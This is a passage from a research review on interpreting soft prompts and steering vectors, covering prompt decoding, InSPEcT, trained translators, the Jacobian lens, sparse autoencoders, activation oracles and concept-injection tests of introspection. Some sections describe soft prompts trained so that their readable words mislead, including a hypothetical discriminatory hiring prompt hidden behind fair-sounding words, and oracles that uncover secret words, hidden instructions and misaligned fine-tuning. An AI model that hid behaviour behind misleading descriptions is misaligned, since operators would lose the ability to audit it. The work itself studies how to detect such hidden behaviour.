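| Variable push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant push trained on prompted activations, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Variable push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength clearly helped with a vector at one layer but made little difference with vectors at all layers. In the smaller Llama model, a constant strength at all layers did slightly better. Most of the improvement over difference in means therefore comes from training on prompted activations and steering every layer. On *AxBench*, variable-strength steering at all layers scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting in Gemma-2-2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B, though its answers in Gemma-2-2B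 were noticeably less relevant to the question.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. Training on the prompted activations gave lower accuracy than prompting in all four models, and for several types of instruction it barely reduced the difference in activations. One direction per layer is apparently too simple for these instructions. Some also include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "write several sections" can't specify. Training the vectors to make the desired text more likely worked better, but accuracy in Gemma-2-9B was still only 71.9%, compared with 85.7% for the prompt. Combining steering and prompting worked better than either alone. In the same model, a prompt with a variable push at one layer reached 93.1%.

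The researchers also measured how closely steering matched the prompted state. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's own effect, so a value of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. For comparison, they measured the distance between prompts that asked for the same trait in different words.

In Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction to flatter, the variable push at all layers came closer to the prompted state from layer 10 onwards than the reworded prompts did. By that standard, the steered model was in nearly the same state as the prompted one, even if no activation matched exactly. Vectors applied at a single layer had a distance above 1 at that layer, so they left the model further from the prompted state than no steering did. In later layers the distance fell below 1, as the model partly corrected the difference.

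A prompt comes close to the effect of these vectors because the researchers trained them to copy one. *Steer Like the LLM* also covers only single instructions, not the long system prompts that companies write for their chatbots. Other vectors, such as Sinii and colleagues' reasoning vectors, were not trained to copy a prompt, and it is still unknown whether any text comes close to their effect.

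## Can a soft prompt be put into words?

A description in words could tell an operator what a soft prompt does, even if no written prompt reproduces its effect. Replacing each vector with its nearest word doesn't provide one, because the nearest words can be unrelated to the task. Researchers get better results by having a language model write the description, which they call a verbalisation. Verbalisations often name the task and its possible answers correctly, but reveal little about how the soft prompt makes the model choose among those answers.

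### Nearest-word decoding

A soft prompt's vectors have the same length as word embeddings, so one way to read a soft prompt is to find the word whose embedding is closest to each vector. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, did this for prompts of 100 vectors that they had trained to help a small T5 model answer yes-or-no questions. One of the resulting strings included "summarize", "Pokemon", "Cardio" and many Romanian words. The word "yes" appeared repeatedly, but the string as a whole made no sense. Patel and colleagues say that giving the model these nearest words as ordinary text loses all of the improvement from the soft prompt.

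Decoding discards most of what a vector contains, because infinitely many vectors decode to each word. Suppose "good" has the embedding $(1,0)$ and "bad" has the embedding $(0,1)$. The vectors $(0.9,0.3)$ and $(0.6,-2)$ both decode to "good", although they point in very different directions and could affect the model differently.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the nearest words can be. They trained soft prompts to solve one task while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text that the researchers had chosen. For a target text $d$ of $L$ tokens, they minimised

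$$\mathcal{L}(P)+\frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert P-E(d)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(P)$ is the ordinary training loss and $E(d)$ holds the embeddings of the target text. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the vectors closer to the text. The main experiments used $\gamma=0.01$.

The model was a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For comparison, the researchers trained prompts of the same length without the constraint. The table gives averages over all the texts and three random seeds. Overlap measures how many words the decoded prompt shares with the target text.

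| Task (dataset) | Accuracy without constraint (%) | Accuracy with constraint (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective text (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

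An overlap of 94% or more usually means that at most one word differs. Sometimes that word revealed the task. In one soft prompt for the five-label film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the labels. But prompts that decoded exactly to the target text also worked. One classified the same reviews with 50.5% accuracy, though its nearest words were a line of code that keeps a number within a range.

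Prompts whose nearest words correctly defined the task lost about 1.5% of the unconstrained accuracy on average, much the same as prompts that decoded to unrelated text. The loss shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to depth, because later layers can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text. With four vectors the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly perfect.

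Training pushed these prompts towards misleading text, so the experiment shows that a soft prompt's nearest words are unreliable without other evidence, not that they are always misleading. But ordinary training can produce a similar mismatch. Most of the vectors Zhang and colleagues trained were still closest to the random words they started from. Khashabi and colleagues also warn of deliberate deception. A company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority, and reassure customers with nearest words that describe a fair procedure.

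*Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (2025) found the same pattern in models that handle both text and images. Learned vectors near unrelated words worked about as well as those near related ones.

*Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?* (2023) treats a soft prompt as a weighted mixture of written prompts, and reports that some mixture always performs well as a replacement. This is less informative than it sounds, because a vocabulary has far more words than a vector has entries. If the weights can be any numbers, some mixture of word embeddings will generally reproduce any vector. A mixture of many words is also hard to read.

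### Training prompts to be readable

Patel and colleagues tried to train readable prompts. They wanted a prompt to be faithful, meaning that its nearest words capture what the prompt does, and scrutable, meaning that people can understand those words. Restricting the prompt to real tokens guarantees faithfulness. To make prompts scrutable, they rewarded prompts with low perplexity under the largest GPT-2, because ordinary English is easier to predict than random words.

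They tested this reward with RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts. DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, received the prompts and classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Tokens | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
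| 15 | Accuracy | 78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station… |
| 15 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager… |

Accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points, and the prompts were no easier to understand. Repeating a word probably lowers perplexity because a model can easily predict the repetition. On a second task, which was to rewrite reviews in a different style, individual words in the prompts became more familiar but still didn't form meaningful phrases. Patel and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability, or that soft prompts can't be meaningfully interpreted as prompts.

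They also tried PEZ, which adjusts a continuous vector but computes each gradient at the nearest real token. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 38%, the same as with no prompt, while the best soft prompt reached 62%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered yes with one prompt and always no with the other, so they may show little about what either prompt had learned.

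This is limited evidence for a trade-off between interpretability and performance. The models were small, and the RLPrompt experiments measured how much performance fell when written prompts were made more fluent, since those prompts consisted of real tokens from the start. Some loss is likely under any constraint, because the best prompt that meets it can't beat the best prompt overall. But Khashabi and colleagues' results suggest that a soft prompt's nearest words can be made readable with very little loss of performance if they don't have to describe what the prompt does. It is harder to make them both readable and accurate.

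### Patchscopes and InSPEcT

Instead of decoding vectors one at a time, an operator can ask the model what they mean. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a general way to do this. The operator runs the model on a source prompt and records the activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The operator then runs the model on a target prompt that contains a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder's activation at layer $\ell^*$:

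$$\bar h_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The function $f$ can leave the activation unchanged or convert it to suit another model. The forward pass then continues as usual, and the model writes its answer. The target prompt might be "Tell me facts about X", with the recorded activation in place of X.

The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes that moves the activation unchanged to the last layer. The logit lens often fails on activations from early layers, but Patchscopes can insert them earlier in the network. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to have a model describe its activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The model described Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander.

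A correct description can include information that wasn't in the activation, because the layers after the patch can add knowledge stored in them. For example, if an activation encodes only "violin", the model may also mention orchestras. But the method removes the source text, so information from that text can reach the answer only through the activation.

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapt the method to soft prompts and call it InSPEcT. They run the model on a soft prompt of $n$ vectors and record the activations at one layer. Their target prompt lists a few descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by $n$ placeholders. They replace the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones, and the model then tends to continue the list with a description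 of the soft prompt's task.

They tested InSPEcT on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. The best descriptions named every label and closely matched reference descriptions of the task. One for news topics read "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe. When the target prompt was empty or meaningless Latin, the model still named correct labels, mixed with others such as fashion and travel, so the example tasks weren't the source of the labels.

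A description can omit labels that the model still uses. For film reviews with five possible labels, InSPEcT's descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues connect this with the soft prompts' low accuracy of 50% to 60%. Yet with those same prompts, the model correctly labelled 43.1% of the terrible reviews "terrible".

InSPEcT can also help explain how a soft prompt works. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one label, so a model can guess the answer without comparing the sentences. The researchers changed the target prompt to ask which features the task used for each label. The answers contained these words more often after training than before.

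When an answer mentioned such a word, the model also tended to overuse the associated label on sentences containing it. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it compares the description with the model's behaviour. But the comparison combined soft prompts from different stages of training, so mentions of these words and the bias could both have increased as training went on. Comparing prompts from the same stage would be more convincing.

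InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which layer supplies the activations and which receives them. A 32-layer model has 1,024 such pairs. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that most pairs give nonsense, and that trying them all took about 25 minutes per dataset on an A100 processor. They chose pairs by comparing the descriptions each one produced with the true description. An operator with an unknown soft prompt has no true description to compare against, so they would have to reuse a pair that worked on other prompts.

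*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains the vector as the embedding of a new word, which avoids having to choose layers. One such word stood for short answers, and its training answers averaged 90 words, compared with 787 for the model's usual answers. Because the vector is tied to a word, an operator can use that word in an ordinary sentence and ask the model to define it.

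### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They started with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts had been trained on, and added a small LoRA. The copy receives a soft prompt of 20 vectors as input and learns to write a description of it. The loss is the same kind as in prompt tuning, but training adjusts the LoRA and leaves the soft prompt unchanged.

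Training the translator required many soft prompts whose tasks were known. The researchers had another language model generate 5,500 classification datasets, each with five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt on each dataset and used the list of labels as its description. For a second translator, they used a more varied set of 635 language tasks from an existing collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, with each task's written instructions as the description. They trained on 539 of these tasks, adding ten paraphrases of each set of instructions, and kept 96 for testing.

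| Test | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classification datasets | Share of labels named (recall) | 0.80 | 0 |
| New classification datasets | F1, which also penalises wrong labels | 0.68 | 0 |
| New general tasks | Word overlap with the instructions | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| New general tasks | Similarity in meaning to the instructions | 0.427 | 0.269 |
| Film reviews, five labels | Share of labels named | 1.0 | 0.6 |
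| Type of answer needed | Share of labels named | 0.83 | 0.16 |

InSPEcT's score of zero may be partly due to the choice of layers. To save time, the researchers chose one pair of layers by searching on 50 other datasets, then used it for all the new classification datasets. On the standard datasets for two-label film reviews, news topics and subjectivity, InSPEcT and the translator both named every label.

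The recall of 0.80 may also overstate how many labels the translator extracted from the vectors. For a soft prompt about musical instruments, it output "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", of which the first five were correct. But a language model given only the topic could have guessed several of these, since the labels in each dataset were closely related. Comparing the translator with such a model would show how much guessing contributes.

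Labels are probably also the easiest part of a soft prompt to recover, because any prompt for classification must make the model produce those words. One soft prompt distinguished pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow with only 41% accuracy, yet the translator named all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instructions but that the model is too weak to follow them. The prompt may instead encode the labels but not how to distinguish them.

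### Using the translations as prompts

Ramati and colleagues tested whether a few InSPEcT descriptions would also work as written prompts. On film reviews with two labels, accuracy fell from 90% with the soft prompt to 75% with the description, and on subjectivity it fell from 96% to 62%. On news topics it fell from 95% to 8.4%, although the description was largely correct, naming all four topics and adding only "Entertainment". Random guessing among four topics would give 25%, so the model was probably not answering in the required form.

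Kongsomjit and colleagues ran a larger test on the 96 new general tasks. For each task, they generated ten translations and chose the one that worked best on the training examples. They compared the model's outputs with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order and has a maximum of 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average and the translations 0.22, so the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%.

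The original instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, so even a perfect description of the task might keep only about a third of the soft prompts' performance. The 32% therefore doesn't mean that the translator recovered a third of what the soft prompts contained. The soft prompts probably scored higher than the instructions because they had learned the exact form of the answers. If the correct output is "plausible", a nine-word sentence containing that word scores only 0.2.

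The score also includes what the model can do without any information about the task. The researchers found that 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic request for the model's best prediction, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's descriptions. The translations also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that they convey meaning in ordinary language instead of exploiting a quirk of one model.

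Choosing the best of ten translations uses information from the training examples as well as from the soft prompt. Without this step, the score was 0.18. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows how much such a procedure can contribute by itself. It asked a model that processes images to describe the objects it was detecting while a soft prompt was active, then summarised the descriptions into a written prompt. The written prompt's detection accuracy averaged 12.5, compared with 12.2 for the same procedure without the soft prompt. The soft prompt added more on aerial images, at 4.1 points. A similar control for the translator would be to choose the best of ten translations of an unrelated soft prompt.

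### What a task description leaves out

The translator was trained only on descriptions of tasks, so nothing in its training would lead it to report anything else a soft prompt does. Suppose one soft prompt for SNLI makes the model compare the two sentences, while another makes it rely on telltale words. Both prompts would have the same description in the training data, so the translator would learn to ignore the difference. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator describes what the task is but not how the prompt solves it. InSPEcT is less reliable, but an operator can change its question, as Ramati and colleagues did for SNLI.

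The mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues studied mainly made the model question its intermediate results more often. A translator might leave this out and still correctly describe the prompt as an instruction to solve mathematical problems.

The translator's mistakes can also be hard to spot. InSPEcT often produces obvious nonsense when it fails, but for the five-label film reviews, the general translator produced a fluent instruction to sort sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. A reader could not tell from the text alone that this was wrong, so an operator would have to check it against the model's behaviour.

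Kongsomjit and colleagues propose training future translators on tasks built from known smaller steps, so that the descriptions could include how to solve the tasks. A direct test would be to plant a hidden behaviour in some soft prompts, such as switching the answer whenever a certain word appears, and check whether the translator's description includes it.

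## Can a steering vector be put into words?

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the behaviour shown in the texts they chose to make it, before anyone tries to interpret the vector itself. The name is a reasonable guess about what the vector does, but the vector also carries anything else that set those texts apart. Researchers have tried to find out what a vector represents by listing the words it promotes, splitting it into simpler directions, and training a second model to describe it. Each of these methods can give a plausible description that is wrong or incomplete.

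### Why a label is not a meaning

Suppose an operator wants a vector for friendliness and collects warm and curt answers to the same questions. The warm answers also happen to be longer. Let the first entry of an activation represent warmth and the second represent length. The warm answers have the activation $(1,1)$ and the curt ones $(0,0)$, so the difference in means is $(1,1)$. The operator calls this vector "friendly", but "long" would describe the difference between the two sets of answers equally well.

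Adding short warm answers, $(1,0)$, and long curt ones, $(0,1)$, separates warmth from length. The warm and curt means become $(1,0.5)$ and $(0,0.5)$, and their difference is $(1,0)$. But an operator can balance only the differences they think of. Some of the vectors Tan and colleagues studied encoded the answer's letter, A or B, as well as the behaviour.

Ye and colleagues made vectors for "dog" from prompts that stop just before the word, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". An activation at that point probably encodes a dog, but it may also encode bedtime and the expectation of a noun, so they use tail subtraction.

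Vectors with the same label can also differ widely. Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors that point in different directions, but "makes the model refuse" describes all three, so a correct description of a vector's effect doesn't identify the vector.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes words in the same directions as the last layer, which often isn't true. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

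$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final activation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 texts. To read a steering vector $s$, an operator can multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix, and list the highest-scoring words.

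The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often gives sensible words where the logit lens doesn't, although both are unreliable in roughly the first third of the model.

Both methods can list only single tokens. "Prompt injection", a term for hostile instructions hidden in a text, appears as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection". A preference for long sentences may not correspond to any word. The average can also hide an effect that occurs only in certain contexts. Because derivatives describe small changes, the list may not predict the effect of a large steering coefficient.

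### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which researchers have already labelled. An operator might therefore try giving it a steering vector. The encoder computes the activity of every feature as

$$f(a)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a fixed bias for each feature, and $\sigma$ prevents any activity from being negative. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show why replacing $a$ with a steering vector gives misleading results.

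The main example was a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, made from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The control was a vector of zeros, which has no content to describe, passed through the same autoencoder. The table shows the activity of each vector's top five features.

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
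| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

With the zero vector, all the activity comes from the bias. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the bias outweighs it and the list is nearly the same.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Normal activations share a large component that hardly depends on the text. Along feature 4888 this component is strongly negative, and the autoencoder has learned a bias of about 86 to cancel it. Suppose the shared component contributes $-86$. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lacks this component. If the vector contributes 1, the encoder outputs 87. If the vector is made ten times as long, the encoder outputs 96, because scaling the vector doesn't restore the $-86$.

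The encoder also can't represent what a steering vector subtracts. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The steering vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these features, but the encoder can only output zero for them.

A negative amount of one feature can look like a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pushes away from it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of $-0.82$ with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. Moving 2 units against feature 14004's direction therefore also moves 1.64 units along feature 3517's. As a result, the autoencoder's output includes feature 3517 and omits 14004, which gives the operator the wrong explanation.

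Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. If a feature has an average activity of 2 on the positive texts and 5 on the negative ones, its amount in the steering vector is $-3$. This gives the autoencoder only normal activations and allows negative amounts. However, each subtraction combines the errors of two decompositions. They left testing the method to future work.

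### Models that answer questions about activations

Patchscopes uses an ordinary model to describe an activation, and further training can make the model better at this. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language. They trained a model to use activations from conversations to answer questions about the system prompt, such as what tone it specified.

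*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of training questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned with a LoRA. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each recorded activation. After the second layer, the researchers scale each recorded activation to the length of its placeholder's activation and add the two.

The training set had about a million examples. Some reused Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones.

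Because of this scaling, a steering vector and a copy ten times as long give the oracle the same input. The oracle's output can therefore describe the vector's direction, but not its strength or when that strength will damage the generated text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles mainly on models that they or others had fine-tuned on information that didn't appear in the prompt. In a game called Taboo, for example, the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The methods they compared with the oracles also used the model's activations.

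| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% (best earlier method) |
| Hidden instruction in the prompt's code | 59% | 52% (best earlier method) |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% (untrained model) |
| Subject of fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 (method tuned for this task) |

The last test is the closest to reading a steering vector. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt, which is the kind of difference Cao and colleagues made steering vectors from. The oracle had never received differences during training, but its answers still helped a second model work out the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Identifying the subject earned a score of 2, and higher scores required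 noticing that the model was misaligned. That may have been impossible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

These oracles often guess because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list two more problems. Answers can be too vague to be wrong, and an oracle can reconstruct the text that produced an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Given a steering vector, such an oracle might only describe the texts used to make it, which the operator already knows.

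To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions about what a model would go on to say in its reasoning, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the preceding text alone. On their benchmark, where guessing scores 0, the new questions raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five layers at once, training on the model's own writing and using a stronger injection raised the average to 0.435. But they call the gain in capability marginal and report that the oracles still often invent details.

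The way an operator asks also matters. On a test for flattery, the original oracle answered "no" so often that it was right only 50% of the time. But when Bauer and colleagues compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no", it ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time.

Oracles also tend to do better with more activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to reconsider its answer, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A steering vector is usually a single vector, so an oracle may do worse on it than on a passage of text.

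### Which parts of a vector a model can verbalise

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find which parts of an activation a model can report. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of many concepts, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The result is much like a difference-in-means steering vector.

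The Jacobian lens associates each word with a direction. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept vector into a sum of positive amounts of 16 word directions and a remainder. The sum lies in what they call the J-space, the set of activations that a few word directions can build. This J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees between that part and the whole vector.

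To compare the J-space part of the concept vectors with the remainder, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to change its answer by replacing one concept with another, such as soccer with rugby, using only one part of the vectors at a time and keeping the changes equally large. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space part, but in only 5% when they used the remainder. Even that small effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from altering the J-space in later layers.

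Some of this result follows from the method, because the Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on words. But the J-space also affected reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the word direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the part of the hidden concept that lies in the J-space produced the expected new answer 61% of the time, while swapping the rest produced it 28% of the time.

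Other behaviour didn't depend on the J-space. In one test, researchers swapped the word directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage. In another test, a similar swap changed the model's count of the characters in a line from 46 to 65 but didn't change where it broke its own lines.

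A steering vector could therefore change the language, grammar or layout of a text through directions that the model can't report. If asked about such a vector, the model might give no answer, or describe only the small part that lies in the J-space. Even a clear description can be incomplete, because a vector that the model describes as "Spanish" might have other effects through the roughly 93% of its variance outside the J-space.

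This limit may not apply to a trained oracle, which could learn to read directions that the original model can't report. The experiments also don't show that everything outside the measured J-space is impossible to report. The Jacobian lens misses concepts that have no single-token name. The approximation uses only positive amounts of each word direction, so an operator who used it on a steering vector would also have to decompose the vector's negative to see what the vector suppresses.

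### Predicting behaviour from a description

Someone who hasn't seen the source texts should be able to use a correct description to predict how steering will change the answers to new questions. The choice of questions matters for the vector $(1,1)$ from the friendliness example, because a long, warm answer to an open question would fit both "friendly" and "long". If the operator asks for a one-sentence apology instead, someone given the description "friendly" would expect a warmer sentence, while someone given "long" would expect more than one sentence.

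The Jacobian lens has partly passed a test of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one item's word direction for another's, such as France's for China's, and asked the model for the country's capital, language and continent. If the labels are accurate, the answers should change to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst, so a label's reliability can depend on the kind of concept.

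Activation oracles have passed a different test, in which Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracles' answers against secrets and facts that fine-tuning had put into a model. This shows that an oracle can recover some information from activations, but not that it can predict the effect of adding the same vector to another conversation.

### Rebuilding a vector from its description

If a description captures a vector, we should be able to recover the vector from the words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the second turns the text back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. Training rewards the pair for making $\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$ small, so nobody has to supply a correct description.

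The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from three Claude models. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered that figure only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a code private to each pair.

Some statements in a description can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately. The descriptions often contained invented quotations or the wrong historical source, though their general subject was usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true statement tended to reduce the accuracy of the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false.

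A description can also recover most of a vector's variance and still miss the part that affects behaviour. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, 6% to 7% of a concept vector controlled what Claude said, so a description that recovers 80% could leave out all of that part. A stronger test is to rebuild the vector from its description and steer with it. Sparse autoencoders have done badly on this test. Mayne and colleagues cite work by Kharlapenko and colleagues in which vectors rebuilt from sparse autoencoder features were much worse than the originals at making a model translate from English into Spanish.

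Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 by editing a description of its activation. While the model was writing a rhyme, the description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions into activations and steered with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, usually giving a line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

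Putting "mouse" into a description might simply make the word more likely, so another of their experiments is more informative. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed the reward stated in the descriptions, so that even numbers would bring a penalty. Steering with the resulting vector made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector.

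These experiments start with words and produce a steering vector. Describing a vector made from contrasting texts is a harder test, because the describer was trained on whole activations and such a vector is the difference between activations. The autoencoders that Mayne and colleagues studied failed partly for this reason.

An operator without a trained pair can do a simpler version of the test by writing new texts from the description alone, keeping other properties equal, and computing a new difference in means. In the friendliness example, texts matched for length would give $(1,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original $(1,1)$. Because the similarity is below 1, the operator would know that "friendly" doesn't fully describe the original vector. In a real model, a low similarity is harder to interpret because very different vectors can have the same effect, so the operator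 should also compare how the two vectors change the model's behaviour.

### Controls for a plausible description

A method that finds meaning in any vector is little help in understanding a particular one. Testing sparse autoencoders with the zero vector revealed this fault with almost no effort, and an operator could run the same test on other methods that don't rescale their input. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector would be another useful control. If an oracle describes the random vector just as confidently, its description of the steering vector is less trustworthy.

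Repeating the question is a simple way to catch guesses. In a version of Taboo, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

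But agreement between attempts can't reveal a mistake that a method makes every time. A sparse autoencoder, for example, would return feature 4888 for the corrigibility vector on every attempt. To catch such mistakes, an operator could shuffle the descriptions of several steering vectors and test whether each vector's own description predicts its effects better than the others do.

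## Can a model tell that it is being steered?

A language model can sometimes report that someone has added a vector to its activations, even though nothing in its text shows this. Such reports are hard to interpret because steering can also change how the model answers questions about steering. The vector may simply make the model more likely to say "yes" or to mention the concept the vector represents. Control experiments can separate these effects from detection.

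### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had announced the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words with the same "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used for their concept vectors. In each trial, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added a concept vector from just before the question to the end of the answer. Control trials used the same text without a vector.

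To count as a success, a response had to be coherent, claim to detect an injection and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before the concept word, because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own text. In one response that Lindsey counts as a failure, Claude Opus 4.1 was injected with a vector for "amphitheaters". It first denied any injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then claimed to detect an injection.

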